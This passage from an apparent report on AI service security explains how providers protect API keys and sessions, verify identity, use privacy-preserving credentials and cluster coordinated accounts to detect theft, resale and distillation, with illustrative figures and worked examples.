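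Proof-of-possession, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 9449, works for apps and other programs. The program signs a short statement for every request, giving the time, a unique number and the address it is contacting. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the access token. Someone who intercepts a statement can't use it at a different address, and the service can reject a statement that arrives late or more than once.

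Mutual TLS performs the check when the encrypted connection opens. Normally only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, but here the client presents one too and proves that it holds the matching private key. This suits companies whose servers connect to each other, but it is awkward for ordinary customers, who would have to install and renew certificates.

All three methods depend on where the private key is stored. If a program stores it in a file next to the access token, an infostealer can take both. The service also has to stop accepting unbound credentials, such as ordinary API keys, because thieves can steal and use those.

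Adoption is at an early stage, at least for browsers. Okta notes that Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support DBSC, but each website must also add support on its own servers.

Malware that acts from the victim's own device gets past all of these methods. It can send requests through the signed-in browser, which will renew the cookie as usual, so the requests come with the right key, from the right device and home connection. But the attacker has to keep the computer infected and can work only while it is switched on, which is much less convenient than buying thousands of tokens in a file.

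### Asking the user to sign in again

An AI service can ask for a fresh sign-in before actions that would let a thief do lasting damage, such as creating an API key, raising a spending limit, turning off usage alerts or exporting old conversations. Unit 42 warns that thieves with a developer's account can create new keys, remove billing limits and disable alerts. If the service asked for a passkey first, a stolen session token alone would not be enough to do any of this.

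The sign-in check doesn't stop a thief from sending prompts to the model, because a service can't require a sign-in before every prompt. Malware on the victim's device can also wait for the owner to pass the check and then act. Services can reduce the risk from malware by asking the owner to approve the specific change, such as "raise the monthly limit to $5,000", on a separate phone.

### Limiting what a key can do

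Key scoping means giving each key only the permissions it needs. For example, a key for a customer-service chatbot might work with only one cheap model and only from the company's own servers. METR kept its keys for public models separate from those for unreleased ones. The researcher whose server leaked had no access to the more sensitive keys, so the attacker could use only models that were available to any paying customer.

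A key's permissions can also expand without its owner noticing. KPMG describes a default setting in Google Cloud that can let old keys, created for services such as Maps, access Gemini too. Developers often put Maps keys in public web pages, where they are not meant to be secret. A key that was harmless when published can therefore later let strangers use Gemini at the owner's expense.

Restricting a key to certain internet addresses stops most resale, because a transfer station sends requests from its own servers. A thief who controls the owner's server can still use the key from there, as METR's attacker could have done after setting up lasting access to the server.

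A spending cap limits the loss even when nobody notices the theft. At the average rates in the table of losses, a cap of $500 would have stopped the thefts after about 3, 18 and 25 minutes, plus any delay in billing. METR could not set one, because the AI developer had given it free credits and offered no spending limit for that type of key. A provider that gives large allowances to researchers or partners should therefore let them cap usage as well as spending.

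A thief who reaches the spending cap also stops the owner's programs, so a company that can't tolerate an interruption may set the cap too high to be useful. A flat-price subscription may have no extra bill to cap, so the thief uses up the owner's allowance instead.

### Finding leaks and cancelling keys

Automatic scanners look for text in the format of a known type of key. GitHub checks code as developers upload it to public projects and blocks many credentials, though developers can override the block. Cybernews reports that GitHub's default settings miss Google keys, which may help explain why so many working Gemini keys remain public.

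The owner of an exposed key has to cancel it at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the code leaves it in the earlier versions that GitHub keeps. GitGuardian gave an AI agent a test project with nine hidden credentials, and the agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including one that the test's designers had added and then removed in the next change.

Cancelling a key may not take effect immediately. *Google API keys can remain usable for up to 23 minutes* describes an experiment in which researchers deleted keys and kept sending requests. Some of Google's servers rejected a deleted key within seconds, while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. At the rate the Mexican developers lost money, a 23-minute delay would cost about $650. The researchers also pointed to a four-second delay at Amazon, during which an attacker could create new credentials.

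The owner of an infected computer should clean it, or switch to another one, before signing in again, because some of the malware that Anthropic studied kept monitoring the device and sent the attacker every new session after a reset. The provider should also find and cancel any keys that the attacker created from the stolen account.

### A thief or a travelling owner?

If these measures fail, the provider may still notice that an account's behaviour has changed. For example, a designer in Lisbon might send a chatbot about 40 questions a day from one laptop, nearly all during working hours. If requests then start arriving from Singapore at 3 a.m. Lisbon time, the designer may be on a business trip, or a thief may have copied the session token.

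The next table gives illustrative figures for how often four signs appear in owners' sessions and in hijacked ones. The ratio is the second percentage divided by the first.

| Sign | Owners' sessions | Hijacked sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New country | 2% | 60% | 30 |
| Unfamiliar device | 1% | 80% | 80 |
| Unusual hours | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| At least 20 times the usual number of requests | 0.2% | 40% | 200 |

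If the signs are independent of one another, the service can combine them by multiplication:

odds of theft = starting odds × ratio for each sign

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hijacked, so the starting odds of a hijacking are 1 to 9,999. Each warning sign that is absent lowers those odds. Only 20% of hijacked sessions use a familiar device, compared with 99% of owners' sessions, so a familiar device multiplies the odds by about 0.2. A normal number of requests multiplies them by about 0.6.

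| What the service sees | Chance of a hijacked session |
|---|---|
| New country and unusual hours, but the usual laptop and a normal number of requests | 0.2% |
| New country, hours and device, but a normal number of requests | 42% |
| All four signs | 99.6% |
| None of the signs | 0.0003% |

The travelling designer probably belongs in the first row. The laptop is the same, and the hours have changed only because 3 a.m. in Lisbon is mid-morning in Singapore. A thief who loads the token on another machine and starts collecting answers in bulk belongs in the third. In the second row, the service can't tell whether it is dealing with the owner or a thief, so it could ask for a fresh sign-in, which would take the designer less than a minute.

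The signs are not independent. A trip to Singapore changes both country and hours, so multiplying both ratios counts the trip twice. Without the ratio for hours, the 42% falls to 13%. A provider would have to measure how often the signs occur together among its own customers before relying on such a score.

Timing can provide stronger evidence. If the Lisbon laptop sent a question ten minutes before the first request from Singapore, the designer can't have made the journey in between. But one connection might go through a VPN, or the designer might have left a program running at home.

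The method wrongly flags some honest users. If the designer's laptop broke on the trip and the replacement spent its first night running a coding agent, all four signs would be present even though nobody had stolen the session. The method also misses careful thieves. Someone who connects through a residential proxy in Lisbon, copies the laptop's browser details and sends a few dozen requests during the day shows none of the signs. A device-bound credential would help here because the thief can't copy the browser's private key. Malware on the designer's own laptop would still pass that check, and only an unusual number or type of requests might reveal it.

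API keys need different warning signs because the servers that use them stay in one place and may run all night. Shivam suggests watching for sudden growth in usage, unfamiliar models and new regions. In the CrowdStrike case, the attacker's requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, whereas a company's own app tends to send similar requests to the same model. The attacker also sent small test requests to check that the service was still available.

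A sudden rise in usage is a weak sign of a stolen key if the owner's usage is always erratic. METR often runs large experiments and was used to seeing spurious errors about request limits, so the thief's traffic did not stand out. On METR's usage dashboard, some staff couldn't see the requests that had exceeded the limits, and no bill arrived because the credits were free. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

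A thief with many keys can also keep the extra traffic on each one small. Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist whose software rotated requests among stolen keys so that they blended in with the owners' traffic. If a thief spread 10,000 requests a day over 200 keys (again, illustrative figures), each owner would see only 50 extra, and a business that normally sends thousands would have little chance of noticing. The provider can see all 200 accounts, so it has a better chance of detecting the theft if it looks for the same unusual prompts in many of them.

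## Checking identity before granting higher limits

Protecting sessions and keys does not stop an operator who opens new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. A provider can make new accounts harder to get by asking for evidence of who is behind each one before raising its limits or unlocking a sensitive model. The evidence ranges from a working email address to a passport and a live photograph.

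### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | What it costs an honest user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Somebody can read messages sent to the address | A minute | Disposable addresses and software that reads the confirmation |
| Phone | Somebody can receive a text at the number | A mobile number from an accepted country | Suppliers who sell numbers in bulk |
| Payment card | The card company accepts a charge today | A card that works abroad | Stolen and virtual cards |
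| Organisation | A registered business exists and the applicant may act for it | Paperwork, which a new or informal group may lack | Shell companies |
| Government document and selfie | A person who matched the document was present at the check | Sensitive personal data | Forgeries, paid recruits and relayed checks |

The first three checks can't show that two accounts belong to different people, because one person can have several addresses, numbers and cards. A document check can show this if the provider keeps a record of the documents it has seen. When OpenAI introduced the check for organisations in 2025, Singh reported in Business Standard that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation.

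Simple checks still stop crude attacks. Okta studied an AI video service with a free trial and found more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses, an average of over 400 per address. Many used disposable email domains, which a service can refuse.

Okta recommends that AI services require a passkey at sign-up, but it overstates the case by arguing that attackers can't create passkeys in bulk. One hardware key can register with many accounts, and software can generate passkeys unless the service requires approved hardware. Okta, which sells passkey support, says it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but few services require them, so attackers have had little reason to try.

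### What the providers require

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify phone numbers by text message and refuse landlines and internet-based numbers. OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP phone number?* gives these numbers' association with fraud as the reason. Anthropic also requires the number to come from a country where it offers Claude.

The three companies base higher API limits mainly on payment and history, and they have changed their rules in different directions. OpenAI's second paid tier used to require $50 in payments and a seven-day wait, according to *Why is my OpenAI account not moving to Tier 2 automatically?*, a post on the company's forum. OpenAI now lists only a purchase total, $100 for that tier, so an operator with money can qualify on the first day.

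In October 2025, Anthropic still raised limits for customers who bought between $5 and $400 in credit. *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* now rules out raising limits through any deposit or purchase. Customers who use at least half of their limits can ask for more. Stephen and Babar announced that Google was lowering the spending needed for its higher tiers, but Google still requires a wait of 3 or 30 days and can refuse an upgrade after a review.

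Identity documents mostly control access to particular models and features.

| Provider | When it asks for identity evidence | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before the use of certain products, features, models or programs | A physical government ID and sometimes a selfie; business records; or both |
| OpenAI's Daybreak, for individuals | Before its models answer more cybersecurity requests | An identity check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
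| Anthropic | For certain capabilities, and during integrity or safety checks | A physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie; business details for organisations |
| Google's Gemini API | Before paid use | A linked billing account |

OpenAI's general guide doesn't name the models that need verification, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company may ask any user for ID. The rules for Daybreak are more specific. OpenAI says the lower level, Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra need the higher level, Red. GPT-6 Cyber also needs separate approval for the customer's organisation, whose requests must come from an approved internet address.

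Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks that the company runs through Persona, a specialist firm, for "a few use cases". The clearest published link between verification and a request limit is on Anthropic's Ultra plan, where verified accounts have no five-hour limit.

Google instead released its cybersecurity and coding model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gradually to a limited group while it evaluated the model's safeguards, according to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*. Google opened the model to paying developers and businesses on 10 November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*.

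### What a check adds to the cost of a request

An identity check makes each account more expensive for an operator, and a ban shortens the time over which the operator can recover that expense. If an account costs P, makes r requests a day and lasts L days, then

cost per request = P ÷ (r × L)

The next table uses 26 requests a day, the average for Alibaba's accounts in Anthropic's spring count. The prices and lifetimes are illustrative, and the results exclude what the operator pays for the model itself.

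| Price of an account | Life of the account | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 30 days | 0.26 cents |
| $2 | 1 day | 7.7 cents |
| $20 | 30 days | 2.6 cents |
| $20 | 1 day | 77 cents |

In this example, finding the account on its first day raises the operator's cost per request more than a check that makes accounts ten times as expensive. The operator can also offset the check by sending more requests through each account. At 260 requests a day, a $20 account that lasts a month costs 0.26 cents a request again. The check therefore needs to be combined with a limit on each account's requests, and a provider that verifies people and then gives them very large allowances may gain little.

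The extra cost matters most for short requests. At Gemini 4 Carbon's introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 0.7 cents. A $20 account would add 2.6 cents, nearly four times the cost of the request itself. A coding request with 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 25 cents, and the same account would add about 10% to that.

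The more free credit an account comes with, the more a reseller can afford to spend on getting it. Okta found a reseller called Poison Claude that bought accounts with bonus credit on Amazon's cloud and charged customers 5–15% of the official price. At those prices, the $100 credit on a new Amazon account would bring in $5 to $15, compared with at most $1.50 for Anthropic's $5 credit. To deter the reseller, an identity check on Amazon accounts would therefore have to cost it much more than one on Anthropic accounts.

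The risk of losing a valued account can also deter abuse. TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* quotes a user who had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts and would open new ones, but would not risk a Gmail account by experimenting with Gemini. Honest customers have the same fear, and Google has admitted suspending some accounts by mistake. The risk does little to deter an operator whose Google accounts are all new.

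### How attackers get past the checks

The suppliers behind transfer stations sell phone numbers and forged IDs in bulk. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), drawing on Qian's research, reports that when the forgeries fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the verification in person. This is slower and more expensive than editing an image, so document checks probably stop many forgeries.

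Automation makes the simpler checks easier to pass. Anthropic investigated a Russian-speaking criminal group that mass-produced accounts on exchange and marketplace websites. The group's bots filled in the sign-up forms through residential proxies, a commercial service solved the CAPTCHAs, and software read the confirmation emails. The bots also got past identity checks, and the group saved the verified accounts for later.

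The same group used honest people's identities by sending victims to an imitation verification page that relayed everything to the real identity check. The victims passed with their own documents, and the group captured both the documents and the verified session. It then used the session from its own computers. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these accounts were with AI services, but the method would work on any service that accepts a copied session.

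The documents and faces were real, so a better document scanner would not have helped. The same is true of people recruited for a fee. Verification failed in both cases because someone else used the account afterwards, so a provider has to make sure the person sending requests is the person it verified.

### Keeping the identity tied to the user

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes between two controls. Identity proofing links a real person to an account once, and a hardware key holding a device-bound credential then protects later sign-ins.

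A Daybreak member who turns off the required security settings loses access, and has to correct them and repeat the identity check to apply again. OpenAI also verifies the model of each hardware key when the member registers it. Members can keep other passkeys for signing in, but one stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the hardware-key requirement.

This arrangement has two gaps, and the first concerns sessions that are already open. Biometric Update's *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* reports that the key's documented use is at sign-in, with no information found on whether users must present it again before each prompt or action. Someone who steals the session after sign-in may not need the key, unless the session is bound to the device.

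The other gap is that a verified person may willingly sell their account. They can post the hardware key to the operator, and it will work at every sign-in. To detect this, the service has to check the person again, for instance by asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times. Suppose, again with illustrative prices, that an operator pays $20 for a verified account and uses it for six months at 26 requests a day, which comes to 0.43 cents a request. If the service asked for five more selfies in that time and the recruit charged $10 for each, the cost would rise to 1.5 cents a request. The operator would also have to stay in touch with every recruit. But honest customers would have to take the selfies too, so repeated checks make most sense for the few models that could do serious harm.

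### Privacy Pass

Identity checks give a provider, or a company working for it, a lot of information about each customer. But to enforce a request limit, the provider only has to verify that a request falls within somebody's allowance, and cryptography makes it possible to prove that without revealing whose allowance it is.

Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, does this with single-use tokens. These are different from the tokens that a model reads. A separate organisation, the issuer, hands them out as follows:

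1. The user's browser picks a random number to serve as the token and disguises it with a second random number.
2. The issuer confirms that the user qualifies, or relies on another party to confirm it.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The browser gives the number and signature to the service, which checks the signature and refuses that number if it ever appears again.

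The third and fourth steps work because of a property of RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by N. If m is the token and r the disguise, then

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

The browser sends m × rᵉ, gets back mᵈ × r and divides by r. What remains is mᵈ, the issuer's signature on m.

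With N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, which are far too small for real use, the browser might pick the token 5 and the disguise 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the browser divides that by 2 to get the signature, 14. The service can check the signature with the public numbers, N and e, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, while the service sees 5 and 14. Other tokens with other disguises would also have produced 7, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed, even if it compares records with the service.

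To enforce a limit of 100 requests a day, the issuer could give each person 100 tokens every morning, and the service could require one per request. If the issuer changed its signing key daily, nobody could save tokens for later. But people could still sell them. If 1,000 people each sold 80 spare tokens, the buyer could make 80,000 requests that day without opening an account.

Apple has included Privacy Pass in iPhones and Macs since 2022, and Cloudflare accepts its tokens from visitors who would otherwise have to solve a puzzle. A token shows that a request comes from a genuine device. Someone with ten phones can qualify ten times, so a service can't use the tokens to limit each person to one allowance.

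### Credentials with a built-in limit

With Privacy Pass, the issuer has to sign a token for every request. An anonymous credential needs only one signature and can enforce the limit itself. The user's device creates a secret, k, and the issuer signs it in disguised form. For each request, the device calculates a tag from the secret, the date and a counter, i:

tag = F(k, date, i)

F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know k. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed k, that i lies between 1 and the limit, and that the device calculated the tag correctly. The proof reveals nothing else.

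If the limit is three requests a day, a person can produce only three different tags. A fourth request would need i = 4, which the proof doesn't allow, or a repeat of an earlier tag, which the service would recognise. The service can't tell whether two different tags came from the same person, and new tags become available the next day.

Camenisch and colleagues described a scheme of this kind in 2006, in *How to Win the Clone Wars*. Engineers at Apple and Cloudflare have since proposed an internet standard called Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials. Such schemes are much less widely deployed than Privacy Pass.

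The scheme hides the links between a person's requests, and providers use those links to find abuse. If an operator bought 1,000 credentials, the service would receive valid requests that it could not group by credential. It could refuse an individual request but could not ban the sender.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a compromise in which each service can recognise a returning person without learning who they are. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that a person's activity stay untraceable by the issuer and unlinkable across services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate.

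A credential can meet the second requirement by leaving the date and counter out of the calculation and using the name of the service instead:

pseudonym = F(k, service)

To get a credential, a person might show a government document or have a biometric scan, but only the issuer sees that evidence. A person who uses the credential to open five accounts with one AI company presents the same pseudonym each time, so the company can put all five under one request limit. It can also ban the pseudonym. Another company sees a different pseudonym and can't match the two.

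The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. It photographs people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before, and it has enrolled millions. In 2024 Spain's data-protection agency ordered the project to stop collecting data there. OpenAI and Anthropic instead check physical identity documents and reject digital IDs.

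A pseudonym would be most useful for free accounts, because a paying customer usually gives the provider a name and card anyway. A personhood credential could still show that a paying customer doesn't hold fifty other accounts.

### Why the issuer becomes the weak point

These schemes move the problem Douceur identified from the service to the issuer, which has to make sure that nobody enrols twice. If the issuer fails, the cryptography protects the cheat too. An employee of the issuer bribed to create 1,000 false credentials would create 1,000 allowances, which the service could not distinguish from those of real people.

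Issuers also have to replace credentials when people lose their phones. If the new credential contains a new secret, its owner gets a new pseudonym and a clean record. A banned person could then return every month if the issuer freely replaced credentials that often.

With several issuers, people would not depend on a single organisation that could exclude them or fail. But unless the issuers compared their records, someone who enrolled with five of them would have five allowances. The service could accept only one issuer. It could also divide the limit by the number of issuers it accepts, but that would penalise honest people who have only one credential.

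Personhood credentials don't stop recruitment either, because a person who passes a passport check for money could also sell a credential. But each recruit could supply only one allowance at a given service, so an operator who wanted 25,000 accounts there would need 25,000 people.

### Privacy, exclusion and breaches

Many developers object to sending a face scan and passport to an outside company just to use an AI model. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 covers ID images, ID numbers, dates of birth and templates of facial geometry.

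Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum it needs, doesn't train models on the data and uses it only for verification and its legal and safety duties. It also told users that verification would let people with flagged accounts appeal instead of facing an outright ban. Customers have to trust the company to keep its promises about the data. With an anonymous credential, the AI company would never receive the data, though the issuer still might.

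Document checks also exclude people. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification. Others have a document that the provider won't accept, such as a temporary paper licence. Cheaper checks also exclude people, on a smaller scale. In clairebear1's post *Why do we need phone number verification for enterprise codex accounts?*, a developer complained that OpenAI's limit on accounts per phone number was holding up a paying team. The hardware keys made for OpenAI accounts cost $68 a pair, although any compatible key will do.

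Passing the check doesn't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer says their document passed the scan but their application failed without explanation. That is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that its staff can't override results or give details of a decision. It has also apologised for a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed some people's Daybreak access.

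OpenAI responds to the concern that identity checks exclude some people by saying that those who fail can keep the access they already have. That is reasonable if verification unlocks only a few sensitive models, but much less so if ordinary use comes to depend on it. A provider could also offer other ways to qualify, such as a refundable deposit, a longer waiting period or an employer's confirmation. People running account networks would use the easiest of these, so each would need its own limit.

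The third objection is that collections of identity documents attract thieves. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that such collections concentrate sensitive information and can create new security risks. Anthropic's investigations found that a Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and that criminals stole hundreds of thousands of national identifiers from a technology company. Records like these may help forgers get past later identity checks, and people whose facial data is stolen can't change their faces as they would a password.

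Anthropic leaves the images encrypted with Persona and opens them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal. This protects the images if someone breaks into Anthropic's systems, but it makes Persona a more valuable target. A safer design would delete the images after the check and keep only the result and a scrambled code for the document number, so the service could recognise a second attempt with the same document. The service would need to store the secret used to make the codes separately, because a thief who had both could recover the numbers by trying every possible one.

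## Finding coordinated accounts from their behaviour

An operator with forged documents or paid recruits can get accounts past an identity check and keep each one within its request limit. Each account may look ordinary by itself, but the provider can compare accounts. One operator's accounts usually run on the same software and do parts of the same job, so they tend to resemble each other more than separate customers' accounts do.

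### What coordinated accounts have in common

Payment details are the most direct link between accounts. If one card pays for forty accounts under different names, the provider has good reason to investigate. Accounts may also share a rented server or identical browser details. Home internet addresses are weaker evidence, because two accounts that repeatedly connect from the same addresses may only be using the same proxy service.

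Timing can link accounts that share none of these details. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek's accounts were synchronised by load balancing, in which software divides requests among accounts to help keep each one under its cap. This can also make the accounts' daily totals unusually similar. If the software crashes, all the accounts stop sending requests in the same minute.

Similar prompts help a provider find coordinated accounts because the operator can't hide the prompts from the provider. In OpenAI's July case, a search for related prompts raised the number of known users from just over 4,000 to more than 15,000.

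Transfer stations also link accounts when they move a customer between them. Okta found that Poison Claude assigned each request to an account in its pool without showing the customer which one. Software that uses an API often resends the whole conversation with each new question, so if the ninth question goes through one account and the tenth through another, the same long history appears in both. A provider could look for these repeats by comparing short codes calculated from the text, without having staff read the conversations.

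Coordinated accounts may also switch to a new model together, as many of MiniMax's did. But many honest customers try a new model on its first day too. 500 accounts switching within the same few minutes would be more suspicious, since that suggests somebody changed one setting in a central program. However, an update to a popular coding tool could also switch thousands of unrelated customers at once.

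### Turning links into groups

A provider can represent all this as a graph, a network in which each point is an account and each line is a link between two accounts. Some links are much stronger evidence than others, so the provider needs to weight them. One simple method gives more weight to rarer attributes. If n of a service's N accounts have an attribute, then

weight = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

Each extra point means the attribute is ten times rarer. The table applies the formula to a service with 100 million accounts, using illustrative counts.

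| What two accounts share | Accounts that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A payment card | 4 | 7.4 |
| An unusual instruction added to every prompt | 1,000 | 5 |
| A university network | 10,000 | 4 |
| A switch to a new model in the same ten minutes | 100,000 | 3 |
| A popular coding tool | 10 million | 1 |

Suppose the provider adds up the weights of the attributes that each pair of accounts shares, and links the pair if the total is at least 7. Two students who use the same university network and coding tool score 5, so they aren't linked. Two accounts that add the same unusual instruction and switch models at the same time score 8 and are linked. Adding the weights assumes that the attributes are independent. If an update to the coding tool caused the switch, adding the weights for both the tool and the switch would count the same evidence twice.

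The next step is clustering, or dividing the graph into groups. The simplest method puts two accounts in the same group if a chain of links connects them, however long. A family of four who share a card form a small group, which the provider can ignore. But one account can connect two unrelated groups. If an office worker sells a transfer station access to their account, that account may link the station's pool to the accounts of 300 innocent colleagues.

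Reviewers can detect a group joined only by a chain of links by checking how many of the possible links exist. A group of 400 accounts has 79,800 possible pairs, but a chain needs only 399 links to connect them all. Reviewers can also check a random sample. If all 50 accounts in a sample are abusive, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 6% of the group is innocent, though in a group of 5,000 that could still be 300 people.

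### SynchroTrap at Facebook

Facebook used this approach on a large scale more than a decade ago. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that looked for accounts doing the same things at about the same time. It covered five activities on Facebook and Instagram: liking pages, following people, installing apps, uploading photos and logging in.

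For each action, SynchroTrap recorded the account, the time and an object, such as the page that the user liked or the IP address they logged in from. Two actions matched if they involved the same object and happened within a set period, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts was the share of their actions that matched:

similarity = matched actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

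For example, if account A logged in 10 times from an address in a week, account B logged in 12 times, and 8 of the logins matched, their similarity was 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8), or 57%. SynchroTrap linked pairs whose similarity was above a threshold, which Facebook kept secret, and grouped accounts connected by a chain of links.

Facebook had over 600 million daily users, far too many to compare every pair. SynchroTrap compared only accounts that had used the same address or acted on the same target. If 100 million accounts fell into separate groups of 1,000, this would reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about 100,000.

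Facebook's security staff found that almost every account in a group of 200 or more was malicious, so they discarded smaller groups. In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than 2 million accounts. For each of the five activities, Facebook's other systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

The staff manually checked random samples of the flagged accounts. They confirmed that 99.0% of the accounts sampled for page likes were malicious, as were 99.7% for Instagram follows and all of those for the other three activities. If the samples were representative, SynchroTrap wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts that month. The checks don't show how many malicious accounts it missed.

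Many of the flagged accounts belonged to real people. Of the accounts that reviewers classified for app installation, 28.6% were fake. Attackers had taken over another 42.9% through malware and 21.4% by tricking the owners. For each activity, 5% to 15% of the accounts were caught twice, partly because somebody had passed the CAPTCHA or text-message check that Facebook sent after the first detection.

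Operators can avoid this kind of detection by making their accounts act at different times. Cao and colleagues argue that spreading actions out is expensive, because attackers rent machines by the hour and have deadlines. They also give an upper bound on the number of accounts that could act on one object without detection. With one-hour periods over a week, the bound is the number of ways to choose 84 hours out of 168, or about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The true limit is lower, but calculating it was an open problem in 2014, so the economic argument is more useful than the bound.

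An AI service would have to adapt SynchroTrap. The 2 million accounts it flagged on Facebook used about 1.2 million IP addresses, and many had enough overlap in their addresses for SynchroTrap to compare them. Residential proxies make such overlaps less informative. AI accounts also have no shared target like a Facebook page, though a prompt template could serve the same purpose.

The minimum group size would also need lowering. The 273 accounts that Zhipu used to extract reasoning would have met Facebook's threshold only if the system had linked nearly three-quarters of them. Okta found that Poison Claude had 881 users, and a reseller of that size might need fewer than 200 accounts.

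SynchroTrap was also slow, taking up to about 15 hours to combine a week's results. An operator could collect a lot of answers in that time. Cao and colleagues suggested using the groups of accounts it found to train faster detectors.

### Why groups reveal small differences

Suppose a provider scores each account on how closely its prompts resemble bulk collection of training data, and scales the scores so that legitimate accounts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The accounts in a careful operator's network average only 0.2. About 42% of legitimate accounts score at least that high, so the score is almost useless for judging one account.

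The average score of a group varies much less than individual scores, because high and low scores partly cancel out. For n independent accounts, the standard deviation of the average is 1 ÷ √n. For 400 accounts it is 0.05, and the network's average of 0.2 is four times that:

z = 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4

About one in 32,000 random groups of 400 legitimate accounts would have a z of at least 4. A provider that acted only on groups at or above 4 would still miss half of the networks like this one, because chance lowers their averages as often as it raises them. With 1,000 accounts, the expected z is 6.3 and the provider would miss only about 1%. An operator who adds accounts to keep the activity of each one low therefore makes the network easier to recognise, as long as the score still shifts by 0.2.

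The calculation works only if the provider chose the group using evidence other than the scores, such as payment details. If it picked the 400 highest-scoring accounts out of 800 innocent ones, their average score would be about 0.8, which gives a z of 16.

The scores also have to be independent. Employees at one company may use the same tool for similar work, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' scores (0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical), the formula becomes

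z = 0.2 × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For a group of 400, even a small correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation between members | Equivalent number of independent accounts | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 286 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.9 |

The links that put accounts in the same group also make their scores more likely to be correlated. A provider can estimate the effect of this correlation by calculating the same averages for groups it knows to be legitimate, such as companies and universities. It also has to allow for the number of groups it tests, because among 100,000 innocent groups, about three would reach a z of 4 by chance.

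### False alarms among 100 million accounts

As with the timing tests for relayed connections, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose 25,000 of a service's 100 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of them. The table shows how the results depend on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts it wrongly flags. All the numbers are illustrative.

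| False-positive rate | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,750 | 999,750 | 2.3% |
| 0.01% | 23,750 | About 10,000 | About 70% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, the provider would accuse about 42 honest customers for every fraudulent account it caught. The second detector wrongly flags a hundredth as many honest customers, but automatic bans based on it would still hit about 10,000 of them.

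Grouping can help by reducing the number of accounts the provider has to judge. Suppose the provider uses shared payment details and timing to select 50,000 accounts, of which 20,000 are fraudulent. The detector with the 1% false-positive rate would flag 19,000 fraudulent accounts and 300 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its flags would be right. However, it would never examine the 5,000 fraudulent accounts outside the groups.

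The real result would probably be worse, because legitimate accounts in the groups resemble fraudulent ones more than the average customer does. If the detector wrongly flagged 10% of these legitimate accounts instead of 1%, about 86% of its flags would be correct. A provider should therefore measure false positives among the offices, resellers and heavy users whose accounts it tends to link, as well as among all customers.

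### What providers and agencies look for

Anthropic uses classifiers, models that sort traffic into categories, and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to recognise distillation in API requests. It has a detector for prompts designed to make Claude write out its reasoning, and separate tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts. According to Anthropic, the main signs of distillation are a huge volume of requests on a few subjects, highly repetitive prompts and content especially valuable for training. Anthropic also says operators most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so how an account was opened can be another clue.

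Anthropic has not published error rates for these tools. It reports that Moonshot's campaign used several types of account and several access routes. This variety makes accounts harder to group because they have less in common.

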